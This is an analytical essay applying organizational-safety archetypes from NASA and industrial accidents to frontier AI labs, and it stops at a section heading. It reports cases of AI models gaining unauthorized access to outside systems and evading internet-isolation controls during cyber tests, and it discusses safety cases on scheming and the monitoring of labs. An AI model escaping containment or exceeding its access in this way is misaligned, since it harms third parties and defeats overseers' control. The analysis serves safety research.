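# The Marais–Saleh–Leveson safety archetypes applied to AI labs

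## What the safety archetypes are and where they came from

A safety archetype is a recurring pattern of feedback loops that explains how an organization's safety declines over time. The idea comes from the study of industrial accidents. Investigators who looked beyond the immediate cause, such as a broken valve or an operator's mistake, often found that the organization had moved towards the accident for years, through many small decisions that each seemed reasonable to the people who made them. Safety researchers call this drift. *Archetypes for organizational safety* (Marais, Saleh and Leveson, 2006) proposed an initial set of six archetypes, with examples from NASA's crewed space program and from general industry. The paper was not about AI companies, but the loops it describes run through budgets, schedules and oversight, so they are relevant to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop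 the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### Loops and delays

The archetypes use the vocabulary of system dynamics, a method that explains the behaviour of social and economic systems mainly by finding their feedback loops. In its diagrams, arrows show how one quantity affects another. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson build every pattern from three elements: the reinforcing loop, the balancing loop and the delay.

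A reinforcing loop is a circle of causes that amplifies an initial change. In the simplest case, a quantity *x* grows at a rate *kx*, proportional to its size, so it doubles every (ln 2)/*k* units of time. This constant doubling time makes the loops dangerous because early growth is so slow that people may overlook it, and by the time it is obvious, it may be too fast to control. The same loop can also produce an accelerating decline.

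A balancing loop, such as a thermostat, pushes a quantity *x* towards a target *x\**. The quantity changes at a rate *k*(*x\** − *x*), so the correction shrinks as the gap closes. Engineers build balancing loops to keep machines steady.

A delay is the time between a cause and its effect, and it can make a steadying loop unsteady. Marais and Leveson give the example of a ship that veers to one side in a narrow channel. The helmsman turns the rudder, but the ship is heavy and does not change course at once. Under stress, he mistakes the slow response for no response and turns the rudder further. When the ship finally responds, it heads for the opposite bank. Even a short delay can cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ship is 10 metres to the right of the centre line, and each minute it moves sideways by exactly the correction the helmsman judged right a minute before. Its successive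 positions are 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and 10 metres, and it goes on swinging forever. Without the delay, one correction would have put it on the centre line.

Delays also hide causes. If a plant cuts maintenance and the first resulting accident comes three years later, few people will connect the two.

### Migration towards the boundary

The archetypes build on a more general account of drift by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety. Rasmussen noted in 1997 that pressure to maintain economic performance and reduce workload moves organizations towards the boundary of safe operation. Close to the boundary, a small deviation that was once harmless can set off an accident. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), illustrates this with the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, where a release of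 toxic gas killed at least 2,000 people in December 1984. The Indian government blamed improper maintenance, but Marais argues that this explains rather little, because the plant had drifted over many years into a condition where almost any change in usual behaviour could have led to an accident.

According to Marais, the movement goes so regularly in one direction because an organization measures performance in the short term, as output, cost or delivery dates, but observes safety only indirectly and over the long term, largely as accidents that do not happen. A manager who drops an inspection sees the saving in the budget at once. The lost benefit does not appear there, and the manager will usually see no other effect, because a single missing inspection seldom causes an accident.

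She plots this on two axes, efficiency and thoroughness, adapting a distinction that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel drew for individual workers. Thoroughness means how many kinds of safety activity an organization carries out, and how often. For a given design and level of resources, a curve she calls the performance-safety barrier limits how much of both an organization can have at once. Pressure to perform moves the organization along the curve towards efficiency. A shrinking budget moves the whole curve inwards, so an organization may no longer be able to meet even unchanged goals safely. The thoroughness required depends on the system. An aircraft's fuel lines need frequent checks, for example, but a car's do not need checking every day. Accidents and regulators push an organization back towards thoroughness, but the memory of an accident and the effect of an inspection both fade.

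Marais concludes that safety and performance conflict less when managers take a long enough view, since a catastrophe halts operations. NASA stopped flying the space shuttle for two years after it lost Challenger in 1986. The argument is good for an organization that expects to survive and to bear its own losses. It is weaker where a competitor could take the market before an accident happens, or where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, because a long view does not then remove the temptation to sacrifice safety for performance. Marais grants that the level of safety may be hard to measure and calls an organization's position on the plane a theoretical construct. She advises staying slightly inside the barrier because nobody knows exactly where it is.

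### From five patterns to ten to six

The archetypes describe the mechanisms behind migration, the drift of organizations. They were developed partly to reduce the work of building models. Marais, then a doctoral candidate, and Leveson, a professor at MIT, had worked with colleagues on a system dynamics model of an *E. coli* outbreak in Walkerton, Canada. They spent much of their time working out which variables and relations between them mattered to the accident. In their conference paper, from about 2003, they offered ready-made loops as a starting point. Management writers such as Peter Senge had already described general archetypes of this kind, and Marais and Leveson narrowed them to flaws in an organization's safety culture. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, from the same period, Leveson argued that new technology was changing how accidents happen. Her model,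 STAMP, treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints.

The conference paper has five main patterns. It lists complacency only as an example under "eroding safety", along with disappointing safety programs and badly designed schemes for reporting incidents. By 2005 Marais had ten archetypes in four groups. Complacency was now a separate archetype, and reporting schemes had become a case of fixing symptoms. One addition was "cycles of error", in which an organization swings between avoiding accidents and avoiding missed opportunities. The 2006 article, published in *Safety Science* with Joseph Saleh as a third author, reduced the number to six.

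Which six is less certain than the number. ISHN's *SYSTEMS THINKING*, an article in a trade magazine for safety professionals, credits the three authors with eight headings, and eight can shrink to six in more than one way, because Marais treats some of the patterns as special cases of others. With reporting schemes placed under symptoms, as in the thesis, seven remain:

- Stagnant safety practices in the face of technological advances: technology changes faster than people's understanding of its risks.
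- Decreasing safety consciousness: a program that eliminates incidents also eliminates the information and alertness that incidents supply, and past some point safety falls.
- Eroding safety goals: an organization closes the gap between its safety goal and its actual safety by lowering the goal.
- Complacency: a low accident rate weakens support for oversight, which later raises risk.
- Unintended side effects of safety fixes: a remedy relieves a problem at first and, after a delay, makes it worse.
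- Fixing symptoms rather than root causes: a quick repair removes the visible trouble, and with it the pressure to find out what lay behind it.
- The vicious cycle of bureaucracy: managers respond to poor safety with more rules, employees grow apathetic and pass on less information, safety fails to improve, and managers add more rules.

The strength of the evidence for individual links varies widely. Marais and Leveson support the claim that punishment leads people to hide problems with figures from American aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration gave immunity to pilots who reported near-collisions, the number of reports tripled, and when it withdrew the immunity, the number fell sixfold. They support the claim that backup systems can make people less attentive with a single story about an Air Force system that had a relief valve and a second valve in case the first one failed.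 An operator commanded the first valve to open, saw the "open" light come on, and left the second valve alone, and the system exploded. The light showed only that power had reached the valve, and the engineers, confident in their backup, had never examined the wiring.

### Stagnant safety practices, worked through

The pattern in which technology outruns understanding starts from a reinforcing loop. A technological advance improves performance, and better performance draws more attention and effort to performance, which motivates the next advance. Marais adds two balancing loops. In one, attention to performance reduces the attention available for safety. In the other, the quickening pace of change leaves understanding of the risks further behind. Both reduce safety, and reduced safety eventually limits performance, so if nobody intervenes earlier, growth continues until an accident slows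 it.

The word "stagnant" is slightly misleading, because safety practices may improve every year and still fall behind if the technology advances faster.

Marais's main example is software. Investigators believe that the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, crashed because its software treated a spurious signal from the spacecraft's legs as a sign of landing and shut the engines down too early. Marais holds that people could have foreseen this kind of behaviour, but the software, system and safety engineers did not detect it. The lag can therefore include things that an organization could have found out but did not, as well as things that nobody could have known.

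Applying the loop to AI is an illustration, not a finding of Marais or her co-authors, but the fit is close. A lab releases a more capable model, which brings in customers and investment that pay for the next one. Meanwhile, the lab's evaluators are still learning what the current model can do and how it fails. Their task is harder than that of the Mars lander's engineers, because most of a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that a programmer wrote. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a proper study of a new model takes nine months and a new model appears every four. Then two or three releases are always in use before anyone has finished studying them. If releases come every two months and the studies get no quicker, the backlog grows to four or five, even though no one has cut the safety budget or relaxed a rule.

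One objection to this arithmetic is that successive models have much in common, so evaluators do not start from nothing each time, and capable models can help with the evaluation. The archetype allows for this. Marais and Leveson include two remedies in their diagram, investing in understanding new technology and developing tools for understanding complex systems, and both increase the understanding that otherwise lags. The thesis adds a stricter remedy, which is to apply a new technology only when its risks are understood. Whether the pattern holds at a particular lab therefore depends on how fast its models gain abilities compared with how fast the lab's knowledge of those abilities grows, which release dates alone do not show.

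### What the authors claimed, and how the ideas reached AI

Marais and colleagues offered the archetypes as tools for accident analysis and risk analysis. In accident analysis, they help investigators model the organizational factors behind a particular loss. In risk analysis, they help people see how risk could arise from decisions that look sound, or from independent decisions in different departments that combine badly. In the earlier paper, Marais and Leveson had described system archetypes as "merely approximations" of real systems, and Marais urged organizations to adapt the safety archetypes to their own problems. The diagrams show the direction of an effect with a plus or minus sign, but they don't show its size or how long a delay lasts, so they can't be used to predict whether or when an accident will happen.

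In *System Dynamics Analysis of Organizational Accidents*, Goh, Love and Lo reviewed eight studies in this field and observed that Marais, Saleh and Leveson drew the 2006 archetypes from existing literature and did not test or validate them. For models of this type, Goh, Love and Lo suggest going through an official inquiry report passage by passage and marking the text that supports or contradicts each arrow in the model. Marking the contradictions matters most, because anyone who looks only for confirmation will find an archetype in almost any organization. For example, the number of reported incidents can fall because a safety program is succeeding, because safety consciousness is decreasing, or because employees are afraid to report.

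Organizational safety reached the AI literature through other sources. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside gave organizational risks their own chapter, alongside malicious use, competitive races and rogue AI. They opened it with the Challenger disaster and drew on research into safety culture and the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are a normal product of complex and tightly coupled systems. They recommended several layers of defence so that no single failure would be catastrophic. The chapter is mostly about what a safe organization should look like. It has much less on how a safe organization becomes unsafe, which is the subject of the archetypes.

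No published work appears to draw the 2006 loops for an AI company. The closest work is on IT engineering. In *FAILURE OF FORESIGHT*, Nakamura and Kijima draw loops for complacency and eroding safety goals, though they credit an earlier catalogue of general archetypes by William Braun. They place both loops in what the sociologist Barry Turner called the incubation period, the long stretch before a disaster when warning signs pile up and people overlook or misread them.

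## How a run without visible accidents breeds complacency

The complacency archetype is a loop that can run even through an organization of conscientious people. Marais and Leveson begin with a system that has many accidents. Managers and regulators respond with oversight, through training, certification, inspection and monitoring, and the accident rate falls, eventually so far that people stop believing an accident can happen. Oversight then looks heavy-handed and expensive, and managers cut it when budgets are tight. Risk rises, but trained staff and well-kept equipment prevent accidents for a while. The cut therefore seems harmless, and when accidents return, few people trace them back to it.

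Part of the delay is chance. Suppose a cut in oversight raises the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 10% (these numbers are invented). The chance of five years without a serious accident after the cut is still 0.9⁵, or 59%. The managers will more likely than not see five years that look like the years before, even though the risk is five times as high.

The complacency archetype is a balancing loop with a delay, so an organization can swing between strict and lax oversight without settling. In her thesis, Marais adds a reinforcing loop. After an accident, an organization repairs whatever failed, which makes the system seem safer, and people feel freer to relax oversight, even if the repair fixed only one of many faults.

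### NASA's silent safety program

The original example is NASA, which built one of the best system safety programs of its time after a launch pad fire during the Apollo program in 1967. Nearly two decades later, the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, described a "silent safety program". After the shuttle's orbital test flights, NASA had declared it operational and then reduced or reorganized several of its safety, reliability and quality assurance offices. According to the commission, NASA did this apparently because it believed "routine" flights needed less of their work. The commission called this reasoning faulty because the machinery was highly complex and would need careful tracking as it aged.

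This is good evidence for the loop because it includes a particular cut, its timing and a probable motive. It does not separate the effect of complacency from that of schedule pressure, since NASA was also trying to keep to its launch dates. Marais finds the same decline after Challenger, as successful missions dulled the memory of the accident. When foam struck the shuttle Columbia at launch in January 2003, managers gave little support to the team investigating the strike, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return.

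Marais and Leveson's remedy is to monitor risk continuously and set the level of oversight by the long-term trend in risk. Oversight would no longer depend on the accident rate, but the organization would need another way to measure risk when there are no accidents.

### Too few incidents, or too few noticed

The archetype of decreasing safety consciousness describes what happens when minor incidents run out. It draws on René Amalberti's work on "ultra-safe" systems such as commercial aviation, which he defined as having fewer than one disaster per ten million events. Eliminating errors and breakdowns makes a system safer where accidents are common, but Amalberti argued that pushing the same measures further in an ultra-safe system can make it less safe. Small failures no longer come to light, people lose practice in responding to them, and managers move money from safety to performance.

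Marais recommends adding new kinds of safety measures instead of perfecting one. She also suggests counting smaller and smaller events as incidents as the larger ones become rare, so that investigators always have something to learn from. She allows that an organization may have to tolerate some accidents to protect itself from a disastrous one. Tolerating accidents suits an industry whose ordinary accidents are survivable, but it would be hard to defend where one accident could be catastrophic.

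Frontier AI labs are far from ultra-safe, and in 2026 they had trouble noticing incidents that had already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August, after assembling further transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For about seven months, then, the company's record looked cleaner than it was. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

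### The O-rings and the normalization of deviance

NASA noticed warning signs before the Challenger accident but kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes this to what she calls the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal because no disaster follows. She described a repeating sequence: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement of the risk, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and another launch.

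The signals came from the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers expected no erosion of the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas wore away 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres) of one, though it still sealed the joint. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, blamed a defect in the putty lining the joint and began to test better ways of applying it. In December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a backup seal, because analysis showed that movement in the joint could stop the second ring from sealing, but many engineers went on trusting that ring. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol engineers argued against launching Challenger the next day. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

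*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Vaughan's account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers know an action is dangerous and decide the benefits are worth it. The managers in Vaughan's account sincerely believed the launch was safe. This difference affects the choice of remedy, because the threat of punishment may deter someone who is weighing a known danger but does much less to deter people who see no danger.

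Normalization also gives people in the complacency loop a reason to believe they are safe. A near miss should counter complacency by reminding people that an accident is possible. NASA instead treated each flight that survived erosion as a reason to tolerate erosion, so near misses added to the record of success. Eventually the burden of proof reversed, and engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

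Marais accepts that the burden of proof shifted but rejects much of the rest. Complex machines never perform exactly as designed, she argues, so engineers set limits and act when performance falls outside them. Erosion was already known in the aerospace industry, and the engineers judged that the ring could withstand the level of damage seen in 1981. Discovering the erosion changed the evidence but not the joint's likelihood of failing. Complex systems also produce countless deviations, and it is easy to pick out the fatal one in hindsight. Marais blames inadequate analysis, poor communication with managers who had already made up their minds, and too much faith in the backup ring. Engineers needed management's support to investigate the joint properly, but they could not win that support without the data from such an investigation.

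Some of this dispute is about wording. Marais attacks the idea that NASA knowingly accepted more risk, which is not how Barkett and colleagues read Vaughan. Marais also grants that the limits of acceptable performance "were stretched and reinterpreted", which is close to Vaughan's point. Her criticism still guards against loose use of the term. A critic who says an AI lab has normalized a deviation should be able to name the limit the lab had set and show that the lab relaxed it without good evidence that this was safe.

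### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a lab has released 20 models without a catastrophe. Treat the releases as independent, and give each the same probability *p* of causing one. The chance of 20 clean releases is then (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest risk that this record leaves open at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes the chance equal to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If each of a lab's releases carried a 14% risk of catastrophe, the lab would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making 20 releases without a catastrophe. The true risk may be far lower, but 20 clean releases alone cannot show that. Ruling out a risk of 1% or more per release with 95% confidence would take 299 clean releases. The space shuttle had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last, and by the same calculation, that record was consistent with a risk as high as about 12% per flight.

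These assumptions make the lab's record look more reassuring than it is. Successive models share training methods and safety tests, so 20 releases provide less evidence than 20 independent trials. More importantly, the next model will probably be more capable than all of them. If the earlier models were harmless because they couldn't do much damage, their record provides very little evidence about a model that can.

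Labs do have other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals that the developers did not intend. One of its four arguments is based on experience with earlier models, and the others concern how the company trained and tested the models. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the main reason for the low risk will weaken as the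 models improve. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

### The case that AI labs are already drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that the labs are structurally prone to the same failure as NASA. From Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, they draw four mechanisms:

- Production pressure: schedules and competition make safety work look like an obstacle. NASA had a launch schedule to keep, and AI labs are racing each other while the United States competes with China.
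- False assurance from prior success: people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The counterpart of the shuttle's successful flights is a model that passes its tests and causes no visible trouble after release.
- Structural secrecy: the division of labour keeps safety information from those who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, operators had dealt with small anomalies informally for years, without systematic reporting. When a relief valve stuck open, they could not make sense of their instruments. In AI labs, researchers' warnings may not reach the people who decide on releases.
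- Erosion of independent oversight: regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification work on the 737 MAX for the Federal Aviation Administration. AI labs write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

The argument is much stronger about the historical cases than about AI. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they state that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often those mechanisms end in failure. They did not include organizations that faced the same pressures and had no disaster.

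The most important caveat from Barkett and colleagues is that full evidence of normalization exists only after a failure. Until then, what outsiders can see of AI labs fits both drift and learning under difficult conditions. They propose to tell the two apart by studying how labs revise their safety policies, a test discussed in the next section. They also concede that AI failures are harder to measure than a worn O-ring, and that AI labs are more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was, but they argue that awareness doesn't help much while the structures that produce drift remain.

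*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account of drift. It reviews a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The review identifies routes to harm that this argument did not cover. In one, teams start by using AI for low-risk jobs such as testing code. The model does well, so they give it more freedom and check it less, until it writes most new software or runs much of the research. By then, the staff no longer understand their own systems well enough to recognize that something has gone wrong. This can happen without a misaligned model, and the weakened defences may cause no harm until a later, more dangerous model exploits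 them.

This is the complacency loop with good work in place of a low accident rate, although the reviewers do not describe it that way. This version may also be harder to reverse. After an accident, a company can restore an inspection budget within weeks, but it cannot quickly restore its engineers' understanding of code they did not write. The reviewers call such scenarios "highly plausible" without robust oversight, but they base this on experience in other industries and did not observe the drift inside Google.

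### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI became public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the company was running models with reduced safeguards for internal cybersecurity tests when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's claim that the intrusion involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

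OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It also brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. On 16 November California sued. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. It seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI says it is working on a problem that "every major AI lab" faces (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic's four incidents lend this some support, but a lab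 can also use a shared problem as an excuse. Barkett and colleagues warn that where no mature safety standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline.

These events fit the second half of the complacency loop well, in which an accident brings oversight back. In the first half, OpenAI would have relaxed its oversight because earlier tests had gone well, and the public evidence does not show that. The company may never have had enough monitoring, in which case the archetype in which technology advances faster than safety practice is a better match. The dates of the 80 incidents would help to show which archetype applies. If most came before July and staff had come to regard them as ordinary, the case would resemble the O-rings. If OpenAI found most of them afterwards by searching old records, as Anthropic did, the problem was that it failed to detect them at the time.

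The suit could affect how much labs know. Pilots reported fewer near-collisions after they lost their immunity, and a lab that expects its incident count to appear in a lawsuit has a similar reason not to count carefully. A penalty for concealing incidents would create the opposite incentive, so the effect depends on whether courts punish the incidents or the concealment.

### Whether the embedded assessors will last

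In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access to its internal systems. The company cannot veto their risk analysis, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

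This is closer to the continuous risk monitoring that Marais and Leveson recommend than anything the labs had before. The assessors can study how models behave and how well safeguards work without waiting for an accident. The idea predates the July accident. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's risk assessment, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the deeper access came after the accident, when support for oversight is usually highest.

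NASA's history is a reason for caution. After Challenger, the agency created a new headquarters safety office under a senior official, but by the time of the Columbia accident many features of the silent safety program had returned. Assessors also depend on the companies they assess. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators whose funding and access do not depend on the developer.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of the arrangement. The evaluators had extensive access and could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check METR's judgment.

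Marais and Leveson's remedy also requires oversight to change with the level of risk, which access and publication rights do not guarantee. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Whether Anthropic tightens its oversight in response to such a finding, without an accident forcing it to, will be better evidence of continuous monitoring than the terms of access.

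## How production pressure lowers safety goals, and what the OpenAI departures show

Unlike complacency, which starts from success, the archetype of eroding safety goals starts when an organization is not meeting a safety goal it has set. The organization can close the gap by becoming safer, which costs money and usually takes time to show results, or by lowering the goal, which costs little and works at once. Both responses are balancing loops on the same gap, so lowering the goal also removes some of the pressure to improve safety.

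Marais adds a reinforcing loop. Each time managers lower a goal, they get more used to setting lax goals, which makes the next reduction easier. They may not see the reduction as a failure, and may even regard it as an improvement. In a subtler version, the goal stays the same but managers keep postponing the deadline. Because each change is small, people generally notice the erosion only after an accident, if at all.

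Production pressure is the outside force on these loops, not a separate archetype. Schedules, budgets and competitors make a slow safety program look like poor value and tempt managers to trim it. But an organization can keep its safety goals under heavy pressure, so evidence that a lab is in a hurry is not enough to show that its goals are eroding.

### Meeting a goal by lowering it

A small model makes the loop concrete (the equations and numbers are an illustration and do not come from Marais). Let *S* be actual safety and *G* the safety goal, both on an arbitrary scale, with time in years:

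d*S*/d*t* = *a*(*G* − *S*)

d*G*/d*t* = −*b*(*G* − *S*)

Here *a* is how fast the organization improves, and *b* is how readily it lowers the goal. Improvement closes a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the original gap, and lowering the goal closes the rest. If safety *S* starts at 40 and the goal *G* at 100, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, improvement closes a third of the 60-point gap, and both safety and the goal settle at 60. The organization then meets its goal, but that goal is 40 points lower than the original. If *b* = 0, the goal stays at 100 and safety eventually reaches it.

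The organization that lowers its goal also looks better along the way if each organization is judged by how close it is to its own goal, even though it is less safe. After ten years its safety is about 59 against a goal of 62, a gap of 3. The organization with the fixed goal has reached 78 but is still 22 points short of its goal.

Production pressure can lower *a* or raise *b*. If managers move staff to products and *a* halves, both quantities settle at 52. They also settle at 52 if managers give up on goals more quickly and *b* doubles.

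The model assumes that 100 is always enough. At an AI lab, the safety required rises as models become more capable, so even a goal that nobody lowers can become inadequate. Real safety also can't be measured on a single scale, and outsiders seldom see *S*. But they can see *G*, because labs publish promises and policies.

### The promise of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set itself an unusually measurable goal. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power, or compute, it had already secured to the problem over those four years.

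*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reviews. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

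A promise with no yearly schedule is easy to keep postponing, because the company can fall behind without clearly breaking its word. OpenAI can also defend itself by pointing to the wording, since the promise was for work on the problem, not only for the team, and OpenAI said it expected "many teams to contribute". The four years do not end until July 2027. But in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company.

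Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. A worsening shortage fits the archetype's pattern of erosion, but if the team was always short of compute, OpenAI may never have treated the 20% as a working goal.

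### What the people who left said

Leike explained his resignation in posts on X on 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own departure. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

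Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that the company's safety work would have to keep improving as the stakes rose with each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. That month OpenAI set up a committee to advise on critical safety and security decisions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the leadership to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than an organized walkout. He also said that the company's communications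 and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risk. A spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he credited the company with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said that for long periods, weak internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He believed the incentive to put speed first affects the whole industry.

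Barkett and colleagues cite Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders among those who left OpenAI, and say several such accounts describe standards eroding as deployment after deployment caused no visible trouble. That overstates Saunders's testimony, which describes production pressure and neglected security but no standard that slipped because earlier releases had gone well. Leike describes a change over time but does not name a rule that OpenAI relaxed. His account and Saunders's are also not fully independent, because both had worked on Superalignment and shared its frustrations.

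### Exits from 2024 to 2026

The departures continued. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported in April 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness, the team responsible for catastrophic risks. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded his team too.

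In early 2026 OpenAI ended its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It was not a successor to Superalignment, so its end is weak evidence about technical safety research. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left in July.

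The changes that month affected safety work more directly. OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Safety staff may gain more influence over how researchers build models, but they may also have to answer to people with release dates to meet.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Achiam objected that the public could not judge such a serious step without knowing what kind of information was involved. The next day David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic*. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current policy on catastrophic risks.

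Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture more than its rules. He wrote that the company sprints from launch to launch with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central argument, that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable.

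Robinson's serious charge is a poor fit for eroding goals. He describes a method that has stayed much the same while the technology has become more dangerous. That is closer to the archetype of stagnant safety practices, so the remedy is different. Restoring OpenAI's old standards would not satisfy him, because he wants precautions like those of the nuclear industry.

### Departures as a cause of drift

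A resignation may be a symptom of drift and can also make it worse. Marais's diagram includes an organization's "ability to withstand pressure", which depends partly on who takes part when managers discuss a deadline. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough political capital to win arguments over its compute. When Leike left, a colleague quoted in Fortune (2024) wrote that "no one pushed harder than he did" for safe AGI. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real power.

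If these people were right about their colleagues, each exit lowered *a*, raised *b*, or did both. Weaker goals would then lead more safety staff to leave, creating a reinforcing loop. This loop is an inference, but it could be tested by comparing decisions before and after a particular exit. The five sources who saw the compute shortage worsen after November 2023 provide a little evidence of this kind, since Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. The account of the source who dated the shortage to the team's beginnings is evidence against the loop.

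### Other explanations for the exits

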